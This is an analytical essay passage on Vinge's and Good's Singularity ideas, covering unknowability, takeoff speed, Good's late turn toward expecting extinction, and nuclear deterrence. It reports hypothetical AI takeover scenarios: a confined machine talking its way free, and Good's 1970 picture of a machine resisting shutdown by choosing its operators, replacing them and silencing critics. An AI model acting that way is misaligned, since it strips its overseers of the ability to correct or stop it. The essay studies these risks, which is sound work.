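Cases that support Vinge are easy to find. Suppose a mind makes ten copies of itself for an afternoon's work and merges them again in the evening. It may have created ten people and destroyed them, or it may have been one person throughout. If a thief merges with an honest mind, a judge cannot punish the thief without also punishing someone who stole nothing. Elections also stop making sense if a candidate can create a million voters.

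But these cases raise questions about how to count persons, who is responsible and who gets a vote. They do not show that nothing would be good or bad. A merged mind's agony would be bad however anyone draws the boundaries of its self. People have also learned to deal with organizations that merge and split. For example, when one company takes over another, it normally has to pay the other's debts.

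Vinge himself used companies as a model. He attached to his 1998 reply an essay he wrote in 1996 for a British science-fiction convention. In it he looked for kinds of competition that do not depend on killing the loser. Bacteria trade genes across a very wide range of types, so a losing strain may still contribute to later solutions. When a company fails, its staff usually take their knowledge elsewhere. He thought competition among superhuman minds might be similar, with the losers continuing to take part, and that such a world "need not be a cruel world". That is a moral judgement in ordinary terms, which suggests that the classical frame still had some use.

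More seriously, Vinge's conclusion leaves out the people who do not change. They would still be separate minds that communicate slowly, as the classical frame assumes. If superhuman minds killed them, that would be killing in the old sense, even if the killers' own selves had become fluid. His argument applies to what superhuman minds do to each other, and much less to what they do to humans, which is what most people want to know.

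Vinge did not think ethics would disappear. Besides Good's Meta-Golden Rule, he tentatively suggested rules that would distinguish self from other by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Under such a rule, the more closely two minds were linked, the more they would count as one. Unaltered people would have the slowest links, so they would be the clearest case of others. The rule does not settle how superhuman minds would treat others, which would determine how unaltered people fared.

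### From a black hole to an opaque wall

Vinge's claim that people cannot know what comes after the Singularity is older than his 1993 essay. In the 1983 *Omni* column, as quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he wrote that the transition would be as impossible to see through as the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole, and that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding".

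No light comes back from inside a black hole's event horizon, so nobody outside can see in. Physicists can still calculate what would happen to an astronaut who fell through, at least until she got near the centre, where their equations break down. Vinge's 1983 image was of the centre, so it implied that people lack a usable theory of the future as well as a view of it.

By 1993 Vinge had replaced the image of the black hole with "an opaque wall across the future". He said that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep their stories consistent with science, had been the first to feel it. They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but then galactic empires came to seem Post-Human, and later even interplanetary ones did.

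Novelists have a particular reason to feel such a wall, because an author who writes about a being cleverer than any human has to supply its clever ideas but cannot. The author can still describe what the being achieves, or what happens to everyone nearby. Vinge himself kept writing about superhuman minds, and in *A Fire Upon the Deep* he divided the galaxy into zones partly to have somewhere to play with the different possibilities.

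Most of the commentators Vinge answered in 1998 accepted that superhuman minds were possible. They most often criticized his claim that such minds would be unknowable. Vinge had compared people's understanding of superhumans to a goldfish's understanding of people. Hanson replied that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all. He argued that because people can think abstractly, they should be able to understand in general terms how a greater mind works, even if only slowly. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people look, as it always has, with no point at which foresight suddenly ends.

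Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He kept the strong claim as an intuition and fell back on a milder one, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had also come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with an extraordinarily good "intuition" that worked unconsciously, as most of the human brain does. He explained that the word "singularity" was meant to suggest a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated one becomes necessary. This is a much weaker claim than "completely unknowable", since it allows that the more complicated model could work.

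This mostly satisfied Hanson. He accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", although Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word".

Vinge's milder claim is easy to defend. Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, argued that people can in principle follow any reasoning a computer can, given enough time and data. Even if he is right, people would not have enough time. If a machine does 2,700 years of thinking in a day, a human who could understand all of it still could not keep up.

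### The words missing from Vinge's quotation

Good raised the idea of unintelligibility before Vinge did, but readers who know Good only through Vinge's essay could easily think Vinge added it. Vinge ended his quotation from Good's conclusions with a full stop after "the last invention that man need make", where Good had a comma. According to a page of quotations on the website organism.earth, Good went on to name the intelligence explosion as the reason, and then wrote, "This will transform society in an unimaginable way."

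Vinge may have stopped there because the rest of Good's sentence repeats what he had already quoted about the explosion. But the cut matters because Vinge then says that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences", although Good had noticed one of them in the next line. Vinge's complaint is still partly fair, because Good stated the idea in one sentence and did not explore it, while Vinge made it central to his essay and named the event after it.

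Good's word is also weaker than Vinge's, because people can know a lot about things they cannot imagine. Nobody can picture a billion years, but geologists can date a rock that old. Good would not guess what principles the later machines would use, but he was willing to estimate when the first one would arrive.

### Steering toward something unknown

Bostrom's 1998 comment made the most important objection to the claim that what follows is unknowable. He separated three claims that people tend to combine under "singularity": that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can predict what follows. The first two could be true without the third. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because this tended to create "a mental block".

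He pointed out that unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that people cannot find out what the world will be like after the Singularity, however little they know now. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to bring about a good Singularity instead of a bad one, because they could not predict how any present action would affect the outcome.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that a government can choose between two policies, A and B. Let *g*(A) and *g*(B) be the chances that each leads to a good outcome, and let *V* be how much better a good outcome is than a bad one. The expected benefit of choosing A is

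(*g*(A) − *g*(B)) × *V*

If nobody can know anything about the effects of either policy, there is no reason to think *g*(A) differs from *g*(B), so the expected benefit is zero however large *V* is. But even very little knowledge can change this. If A raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, and everybody's survival is at stake, A is well worth choosing, even if nobody can describe the good outcome.

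Vinge's argument required at least some knowledge of what the Singularity might bring. He wrote that people could set its initial conditions and make it happen in ways "less inimical than others", but they could do this only if they could tell which ways those were. By 1998 he had accepted this in practice, writing that if the takeoff was slow, it was "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what superhumans might be like.

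Believing that the outcome is already fixed has the same effect on policy as believing that it is unknowable, since *g*(A) and *g*(B) are then equal as well. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) rejected this view on behalf of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), noting that "if the outcome were predetermined there would be no point in trying to intervene." It did not aim to predict whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly.

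Bostrom thought people could predict some things about superintelligence. A superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, economics should explain some of their behaviour. Most importantly, superintelligences would have enormous power to reshape the world, so the world would come to match whatever values their creators had given them. He conceded that people might still have no idea what it would feel like to live in that world. In that sense, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. But predicting what a being will do doesn't require knowing what it is like to be that being.

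Nielsen added that people can make predictions without being certain, as long as they consider some futures more likely than others. Physics already excludes some futures, such as those in which anyone sends signals faster than light. Vinge accepted the point about limits. He recalled once suggesting that a Post-Human world could reach any goal that humans can state and objectively measure, which was itself a bold prediction about that world, and he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would stay out of reach.

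### Event horizon and explosion

Yudkowsky (2007) attributed some of the confusion to people using the word "singularity" for several theories. He named Vinge as the advocate of the *event horizon* and listed Good, along with himself, under the *intelligence explosion*. Writers such as Ray Kurzweil hold the third theory, *accelerating change*, which extrapolates smooth trends in technology. Yudkowsky divided each theory into a moderate core claim and a strong claim.

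| | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event horizon | Minds greater than human will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about it |
| Intelligence explosion | Greater minds can improve intelligence further, which creates a feedback loop | The loop quickly produces minds far beyond human level, up to physical limits |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support each other, since a feedback loop makes it more likely that the future will be different in kind. The strong claims tend to contradict each other, because one is that intelligence will rise rapidly to the physical limits and the other is that nobody can predict anything about that period.

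Neither man fits neatly into these theories. Good wrote of a society transformed in an unimaginable way, and Vinge called an intellectual runaway the essence of the Singularity. Vinge therefore held both the event horizon and the explosion theories, at times in strong versions. He wrote in 1993 that developments people had expected in a million years would likely happen in the next century, which meant he was predicting events beyond the point at which he thought all models failed.

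Yudkowsky explained the strong event-horizon claim with chess. A person would have to play as well as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to know where it would move. The example supports only the claim that the moves are unpredictable, since a beginner who cannot predict any of them can still be nearly certain who will win.

### What supports "pretty bad"?

Vinge had asked how bad the Post-Human era *could* be, which partly explains how he could say that it might be pretty bad even if nothing can be known about it. People need much less knowledge to say that something could happen than to say that it will, so even someone who knew nothing about the future could not rule out extinction.

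But such a person could not rule out paradise either, and could not tell which was more likely. Counting the possibilities does not help. Extinction is one of the four outcomes in the table above, which might suggest a probability of one in four. If we list deliberate killing and accidental extinction separately, the probability becomes two in five, although nothing about the future has changed.

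Vinge described the Singularity as "a throwing away of all the previous rules", but he used patterns from the known world to reason about what would follow it. He pointed to the way people treat animals, and he argued that components of human intelligence would still be useful to larger minds. These patterns support his answer only if some of the old rules continue to apply.

Vinge's best defence is that people may be able to predict that they will lose control even if they cannot predict the details. Under the standard chess rating system, for example, a player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1%. As the gap widens, the stronger player's moves become harder for the weaker one to foresee, but the result becomes easier to predict. Vinge's case against confinement had the same form. He argued that, over the years, a fast-thinking prisoner would find some "helpful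 advice" for its slow masters that would set it free, though he did not know what that advice would be.

Researchers now make many similar predictions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by misaligned AI, a takeover by whichever people control superintelligence, new weapons such as drone swarms, destructive technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated yet, and disputes over the rights of digital beings and the resources of space. The rights of digital beings would cover Vinge's component minds, so one of his strangest possibilities is now a policy question.

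Some of the worst outcomes also depend mostly on what happens before the Singularity, when existing models still apply. In 1998 Vinge described two states racing to build the first superhuman mind, each spying on the other and taking bigger risks as the end approached. He said this could be "a real extinction event". People can see this danger from how frightened governments behave, without understanding superhuman minds.

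The chess comparison leaves out the role of goals, however. A spectator can predict that the computer will win because everyone knows its goal is to win. Nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do with its power without knowing something about its goals. Even whether people lose control depends on those goals, because a mind that wanted to obey people could keep doing so long after they had lost the ability to force it to.

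So a prediction that people will lose control supports "pretty bad" only with the further premise that the mind will not care much about them. With that premise, the argument is quite strong even without knowing the details. People can live only within a narrow range of temperatures, in air that is about one-fifth oxygen, and they need farmland and clean water. A mind that rebuilt the planet for its own purposes would probably disturb at least one of these, whatever those purposes were, and human extinction would then be a side effect, as Vinge suggested in 1998. If the mind did care about people, the same loss of control could lead to Vinge's benevolent gods.

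## How each man later judged the outcome

Good's 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998, he quoted that claim in a third-person biography he wrote for the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He reasoned that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he also thought that people were lemmings. Barrat published the passage in 2013.

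### From competition to extinction

Good only suspected that people would die out, but he stated flatly that they could not stop the machines from taking over.

Competition explains why somebody would build the machine even if everybody feared it, but not why the machine would take over, since a docile machine would obey whichever country built it. Maxwell Cade addressed this gap in 1966, in an argument quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). He argued that a government gets worse decisions if it restricts its machine's information, but surrenders the country to the machine's judgement if it does not. Cade expected the major nations to have to either hand over control or be dominated by nations that already had, so the machines would not need to rebel. Good's lemmings fit this argument well, since in the popular (and false) story each lemming goes over the cliff because the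 others do. But Good mentioned neither Cade nor Vinge in the passage, so we can't tell from it where he got the premise.

Machines could take over and still keep people alive, and Good did not explain in 1998 why they wouldn't. In his 1970 paper, however, he had imagined people becoming "redundant and ultimately extinct" after a takeover. In that sequence, people die out because nothing depends on them any more, even if the machines never set out to kill anyone.

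Good ended the passage by repeating his 1965 prediction that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". He originally meant it as a remark about engineering, since he expected the first machine to resemble a brain. It sounds more like a warning next to a sentence about international competition, because a machine made in the image of its makers might share their rivalries.

### How the note came to light

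Good submitted the biography, but no one read it aloud at the ceremony. When Barrat came to Virginia after Good's death, Leslie Pendleton, Good's former assistant, told him from memory that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She found the biography only afterwards, so her recollection is modest independent support for what it says.

Barrat published his book in 2013 as *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*. The first half of the title adapts Good's "last invention", and the second half is Vinge's phrase. In 1965 Good was describing a benefit with a condition attached, which was the opposite of Vinge's idea. Because of the note, Barrat could combine the two without misrepresenting Good's last known opinion.

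Barrat wanted to warn people about AI, and the note supported his case. He also got small details of Good's life wrong, putting his birth in 1915 and his wartime work in Hut 18, whereas the IEEE Computer Society gives 9 December 1916 and Hut 8. But he copied the passage from a document he had, and there is no reason to think he misquoted it. The bigger problem is that he printed only a few sentences, with an omission, so readers cannot tell whether Good qualified them elsewhere in the biography.

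The IEEE Computer Society gave Good the award for his codebreaking and his work on early computers, not for the 1965 paper, and its page about him does not mention extinction. The one other trace of what he wrote for the occasion is a few lines from his acceptance speech, reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Jack Good*. They come from excerpts that the Atlas Computer Laboratory, where he once worked, had put on its website. In them Good recalls letters he sent to Turing in 1948 and their conversations about chess machines. He writes as "I", which suggests that the speech is a different document from the biography.

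The source for the remark about extinction is therefore Pendleton's copy. It is good evidence that Good held the opinion in 1998, but it shows little about how firmly he held it or what had persuaded him. Few people could have asked him about it before he died in 2009. Virginia Tech reissued three pages of the 1965 paper as a technical report in 2005, but the correction stayed among his papers.

### How large a change of mind?

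Barrat called the note a "U-turn" because he had always grouped Good with the optimists. Good's other writings make the change look smaller.

| Year | Good's view of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 1959 | Utopia or extermination, depending on the machines |
| 1965 | Human survival needs the machine, but the sign of its value is uncertain |
| 1970 | The machines might take over, and people might die out |
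| 1982 | People might build the machine first and then ask it to solve ethics |
| 1998 | Nobody can prevent a takeover, and extinction is the likely result |

Muehlhauser quotes statements Good made in 1970 and 1982. In 1970 Good argued that people could not rely on switching the machine off, because it could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and if necessary have them imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' motivation, "just as we should with politicians".

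Good also thought that if the machines were not conscious, a world without people would be a "zombie world", complex but pointless, because nobody would be there to take an interest in it. He gave such a world a value of zero, which he judged better than the negative value of societies in which most people had lived in misery. He had therefore considered extinction in some detail 28 years before the note, but he did not yet expect it.

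In 1982 Good still had hopes for the ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that philosophers had failed to solve the problems of ethics in 2,500 years, so nobody could rule out building such a machine and asking it for the answers. His 1965 proviso had similarly relied on the machine to tell people how to keep it under control. In both cases, people would have to trust the machine before they could trust its answer.

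Fairly slight evidence might have reversed Good's conclusion if he was already unsure whether the outcome would be good or bad. He and Turing measured evidence in *decibans*, each of which multiplies the odds by about 1.26. According to the IEEE Computer Society, a deciban is the smallest weight of evidence that intuition can perceive. Nobody knows what probabilities Good had in mind, but if he had given survival a 60% chance in 1965 and a 40% chance in 1998, the odds would have changed from 3:2 to 2:3, a factor of 2.25, or about three and a half decibans. A move from 90% to 10% would take about 19 decibans.

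Good's opinion of governments changed more clearly. In 1970 he mentioned a proposal for peace through computerised international cooperation, but in 1998 he blamed international competition. The timing is odd because the Cold War had ended years before. Its end should have made survival without the machine more likely, removing much of the reason to build one, but it should also have made cooperation easier. Good may have been thinking of commercial rivalry or new powers, but he named no competitors.

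### The most likely non-catastrophic scenario

In a talk in September 2005, Vinge said that the Singularity was not at all certain, but was "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon". He added that the Singularity itself could be catastrophic, and asked what people could do to make the bad versions less likely.

This was less optimistic than it sounds. Vinge was ranking the Singularity against other ways of avoiding disaster, and he did not claim that people would probably avoid disaster. Suppose there is a 50% chance that war or some other disaster destroys civilisation first, a 30% chance of a Singularity, and a 20% chance that people survive without one. The Singularity is then the most likely alternative to those disasters. But if half of all Singularities turn out badly, the chance of a good one is only 15%, and the chance of any good outcome is 35%.

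With those figures, Vinge's statement is true only if "non-catastrophic" excludes the other disasters but not a Singularity that goes badly. If it means that things go well, survival without a Singularity is more likely than a good Singularity, at 20% against 15%. His next sentence, about catastrophic Singularities, suggests that he meant the first.

In February 2007 Vinge repeated the judgement in his notes for a talk at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Stewart Brand, the foundation's co-founder and host of the talk, left out the qualification in his summary, reporting that Vinge still considered a Singularity in the next few decades "the most likely outcome". The summary therefore makes Vinge sound more confident about the future than his notes do.

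### Soft and hard takeoffs

Vinge's hopes for a Singularity depended on its speed. A soft takeoff would last years and might be so gradual that people disagreed about when it began and ended. In 2005 Vinge saw "many reasons to be hopeful" about this kind, although he thought changes so large would still make people nervous. A hard takeoff would last perhaps less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He headed his discussion of it "Hard takeoff as a Very Bad Thing", and said it would be more like a natural disaster than a social or technological change.

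The difference matters because people need time to notice and correct mistakes. A team that needed a month to find and repair a fault could do so sixty times during a five-year takeoff, but could not finish once during a hard takeoff of 100 hours. The outcome would then depend on what the builders had got right beforehand, and they might not know they were about to start a takeoff. Apart from an arms race, Vinge imagined a hard takeoff as the side effect of "some random, innocent experiment" or as an accidental marketing triumph.

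Vinge thought there were reasons to consider a hard takeoff plausible and even likely, so he was hopeful about only some of the Singularities he expected. For example, if half of all takeoffs are hard, and soft ones go well 80% of the time but hard ones only 20%, the overall chance that a Singularity goes well is 50%. If nine in ten are hard, the chance falls to 26%.

### People as a backup

At the 2007 talk, according to Brand, Vinge was not convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity. He thought they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, because human minds can work without a connection to a huge network. If a solar storm or a software failure disabled the machines, people could still think.

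In Vinge's argument, the machines have a selfish reason to spare people, so they don't have to be docile or kind. But a backup might need only a few thousand healthy adults with the right skills, out of more than eight billion people, and the machines could keep those few thousand under guard. They could also build a better backup, such as isolated computers in a deep mine, and then they would have no use for humans. If Vinge is right, complete extinction is less likely for a time, but nearly everybody could still die.

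Vinge answered "about four hours" when Brand asked how long AIs would be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them.

He was presumably joking, but the question raises a problem for anyone who prefers a soft takeoff. Four hours is 4% of a 100-hour takeoff, and the same share of a five-year takeoff is about ten weeks. A slower transition gives people more time to correct the machines, but it may also leave them for longer at the mercy of a machine that has no use for them yet. The extra time helps only if people can still correct the machine during those weeks.

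### The return of nuclear war

In the rest of the 2007 talk, Vinge discussed what might happen without a Singularity and returned to Good's old concern. Under mutually assured destruction (MAD), each side deters an attack by being able to destroy the other in return. Vinge called 1970 to 1990 a "narrow passage", in which governments might have used tens of thousands of nuclear weapons within days, perhaps without anybody consciously deciding to. He considered a return to MAD very plausible, and thought that environmental stress could turn it into "a very plausible civilization killer".

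He described three futures without a Singularity:

- In "A Return to MADness", the weapons destroy civilisation in one "bad afternoon".
- In "The Golden Age", population declines peacefully and everyone comes to enjoy a high standard of living.
- In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers.

He thought the third much more plausible than the second, and warned that the worst of its collapses could probably kill everyone on Earth.

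In these notes Vinge wrote that "Humankind's presence in space is essential to long-term human survival", a sentence very like Good's 1965 opening, with space in place of the machine. If a disaster has a 10% chance of destroying any one settlement in a given century, and three settlements face independent risks, the chance of losing all three in that century is one in a thousand. Vinge wanted any major human spaceflight programme to aim first at making launches at least ten times cheaper, though he admitted that cheap access to space comes close to being a weapon of mass destruction in itself.

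Space settlements would protect people against a war or plague on Earth, but Vinge did not offer them as a way to escape the Singularity. If a hostile superhuman mind could travel between the settlements, it could threaten all of them.

Six years later the website Edge asked its contributors what people should be worried about. Vinge (2013), in *MADness*, answered that war between great nations under mutually assured destruction (MAD) was the worst known threat when dangers are ranked by likelihood times destructiveness. He thought the world had survived the twentieth century more by luck than by wisdom. He added that although political tensions build up over decades, the weapons depend on automated systems that act faster than any person can respond.

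Vinge also wondered about "n-way MADness", or mutual assured destruction (MAD) with more than two sides. Two nuclear powers make one pair that could go to war, and nine make 36. Some of those pairs are allies, but alliances can draw large powers into a small country's quarrel, as they did in 1914. Vinge recommended studying how the First World War began, and urged people to resist the argument that MAD is a safe strategy.

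Vinge was comparing known dangers and did not discuss a machine takeover, so his ranking does not show that he thought superhuman machines were harmless. The ranking also depends on what people count. A 10% chance of a war that kills four billion people means an expected 400 million deaths, while a 3% chance that machines kill all eight billion means 240 million. War therefore ranks first if only deaths among people alive today count, but extinction could easily rank first if the count includes the generations who would never be born.

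### Why the two men diverged

By 1998 Good shared Vinge's premise that competition makes the machines unstoppable, but he drew a darker conclusion. Neither man's conclusion follows from that premise alone, because it concerns only whether the machines will arrive. Vinge added reasons for hope, such as a slow takeoff and the machines' need for a backup. Good gave no such reasons in the lines that Barrat printed.

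Their judgements don't strictly contradict each other, though. Good was considering what the machines would do to people, while Vinge was comparing the Singularity with other possible futures. In the example with a 30% chance of a Singularity, Vinge could still call it the most likely alternative to war even if two-thirds of Singularities ended in extinction, as Good suspected.

Vinge's fear of war brought back the premise that had made Good's machine attractive, that humanity had a poor chance of surviving without it. By the survival inequality, a poor enough chance would justify building even a risky machine, but Vinge did not draw that conclusion. The closest statement to it is a remark in Brand's summary that a Singularity "might have cured" the environmental stress that leads to nuclear confrontation. The remark is not in Vinge's notes, so it may be Brand's own.

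Good had wanted people to build the machine in order to survive, but Vinge had good reasons not to rely on it. An arms race to build it could cause the war it was supposed to prevent, and mutually assured destruction frightened him partly because machines already acted too fast for human judgement. In 2013 he relied instead on billions of "good, smart people" and the networks that connect them. If they could avoid blowing themselves up, he wrote, they would have time to create marvellous things.

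Other writers still held Good's earlier position. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, acknowledged in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but thought people had "very little choice" about building them. He argued that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would arrive sooner or later, and that only a larger and more capable culture could deal with it.

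In 1998, the year of Good's note, the science-fiction writer David Brin made a similar argument in a comment on Vinge's idea. Brin believed that a singularity was highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He wrote that the means of mass destruction were spreading to more nations, groups and individuals, so without "a rapid expansion in sanity and wisdom" everyone would be doomed.

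An awful alternative can still happen, so Brin's argument works better as a conditional claim: if people have a long future, they will have become much wiser on the way to it. This claim resembles Vinge's 2005 ranking and is weaker than Good's 1965 sentence, since the wisdom need not come from a machine. Brin put much of his trust in science, democracy and free markets, where people can hold each other to account. He also asked whether artificial successors would think of themselves as human or make people obsolete.

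Brin worried most about too many people gaining destructive power. Vinge took that danger seriously in 2013, but he thought mutually assured destruction (MAD) should be more frightening, because hundreds of thousands of the most creative people in the most powerful societies work on it. Greater intelligence might help catch a lone attacker with a homemade virus, but it is a doubtful remedy for MAD, because some of the cleverest people alive already work on making the weapons more effective.
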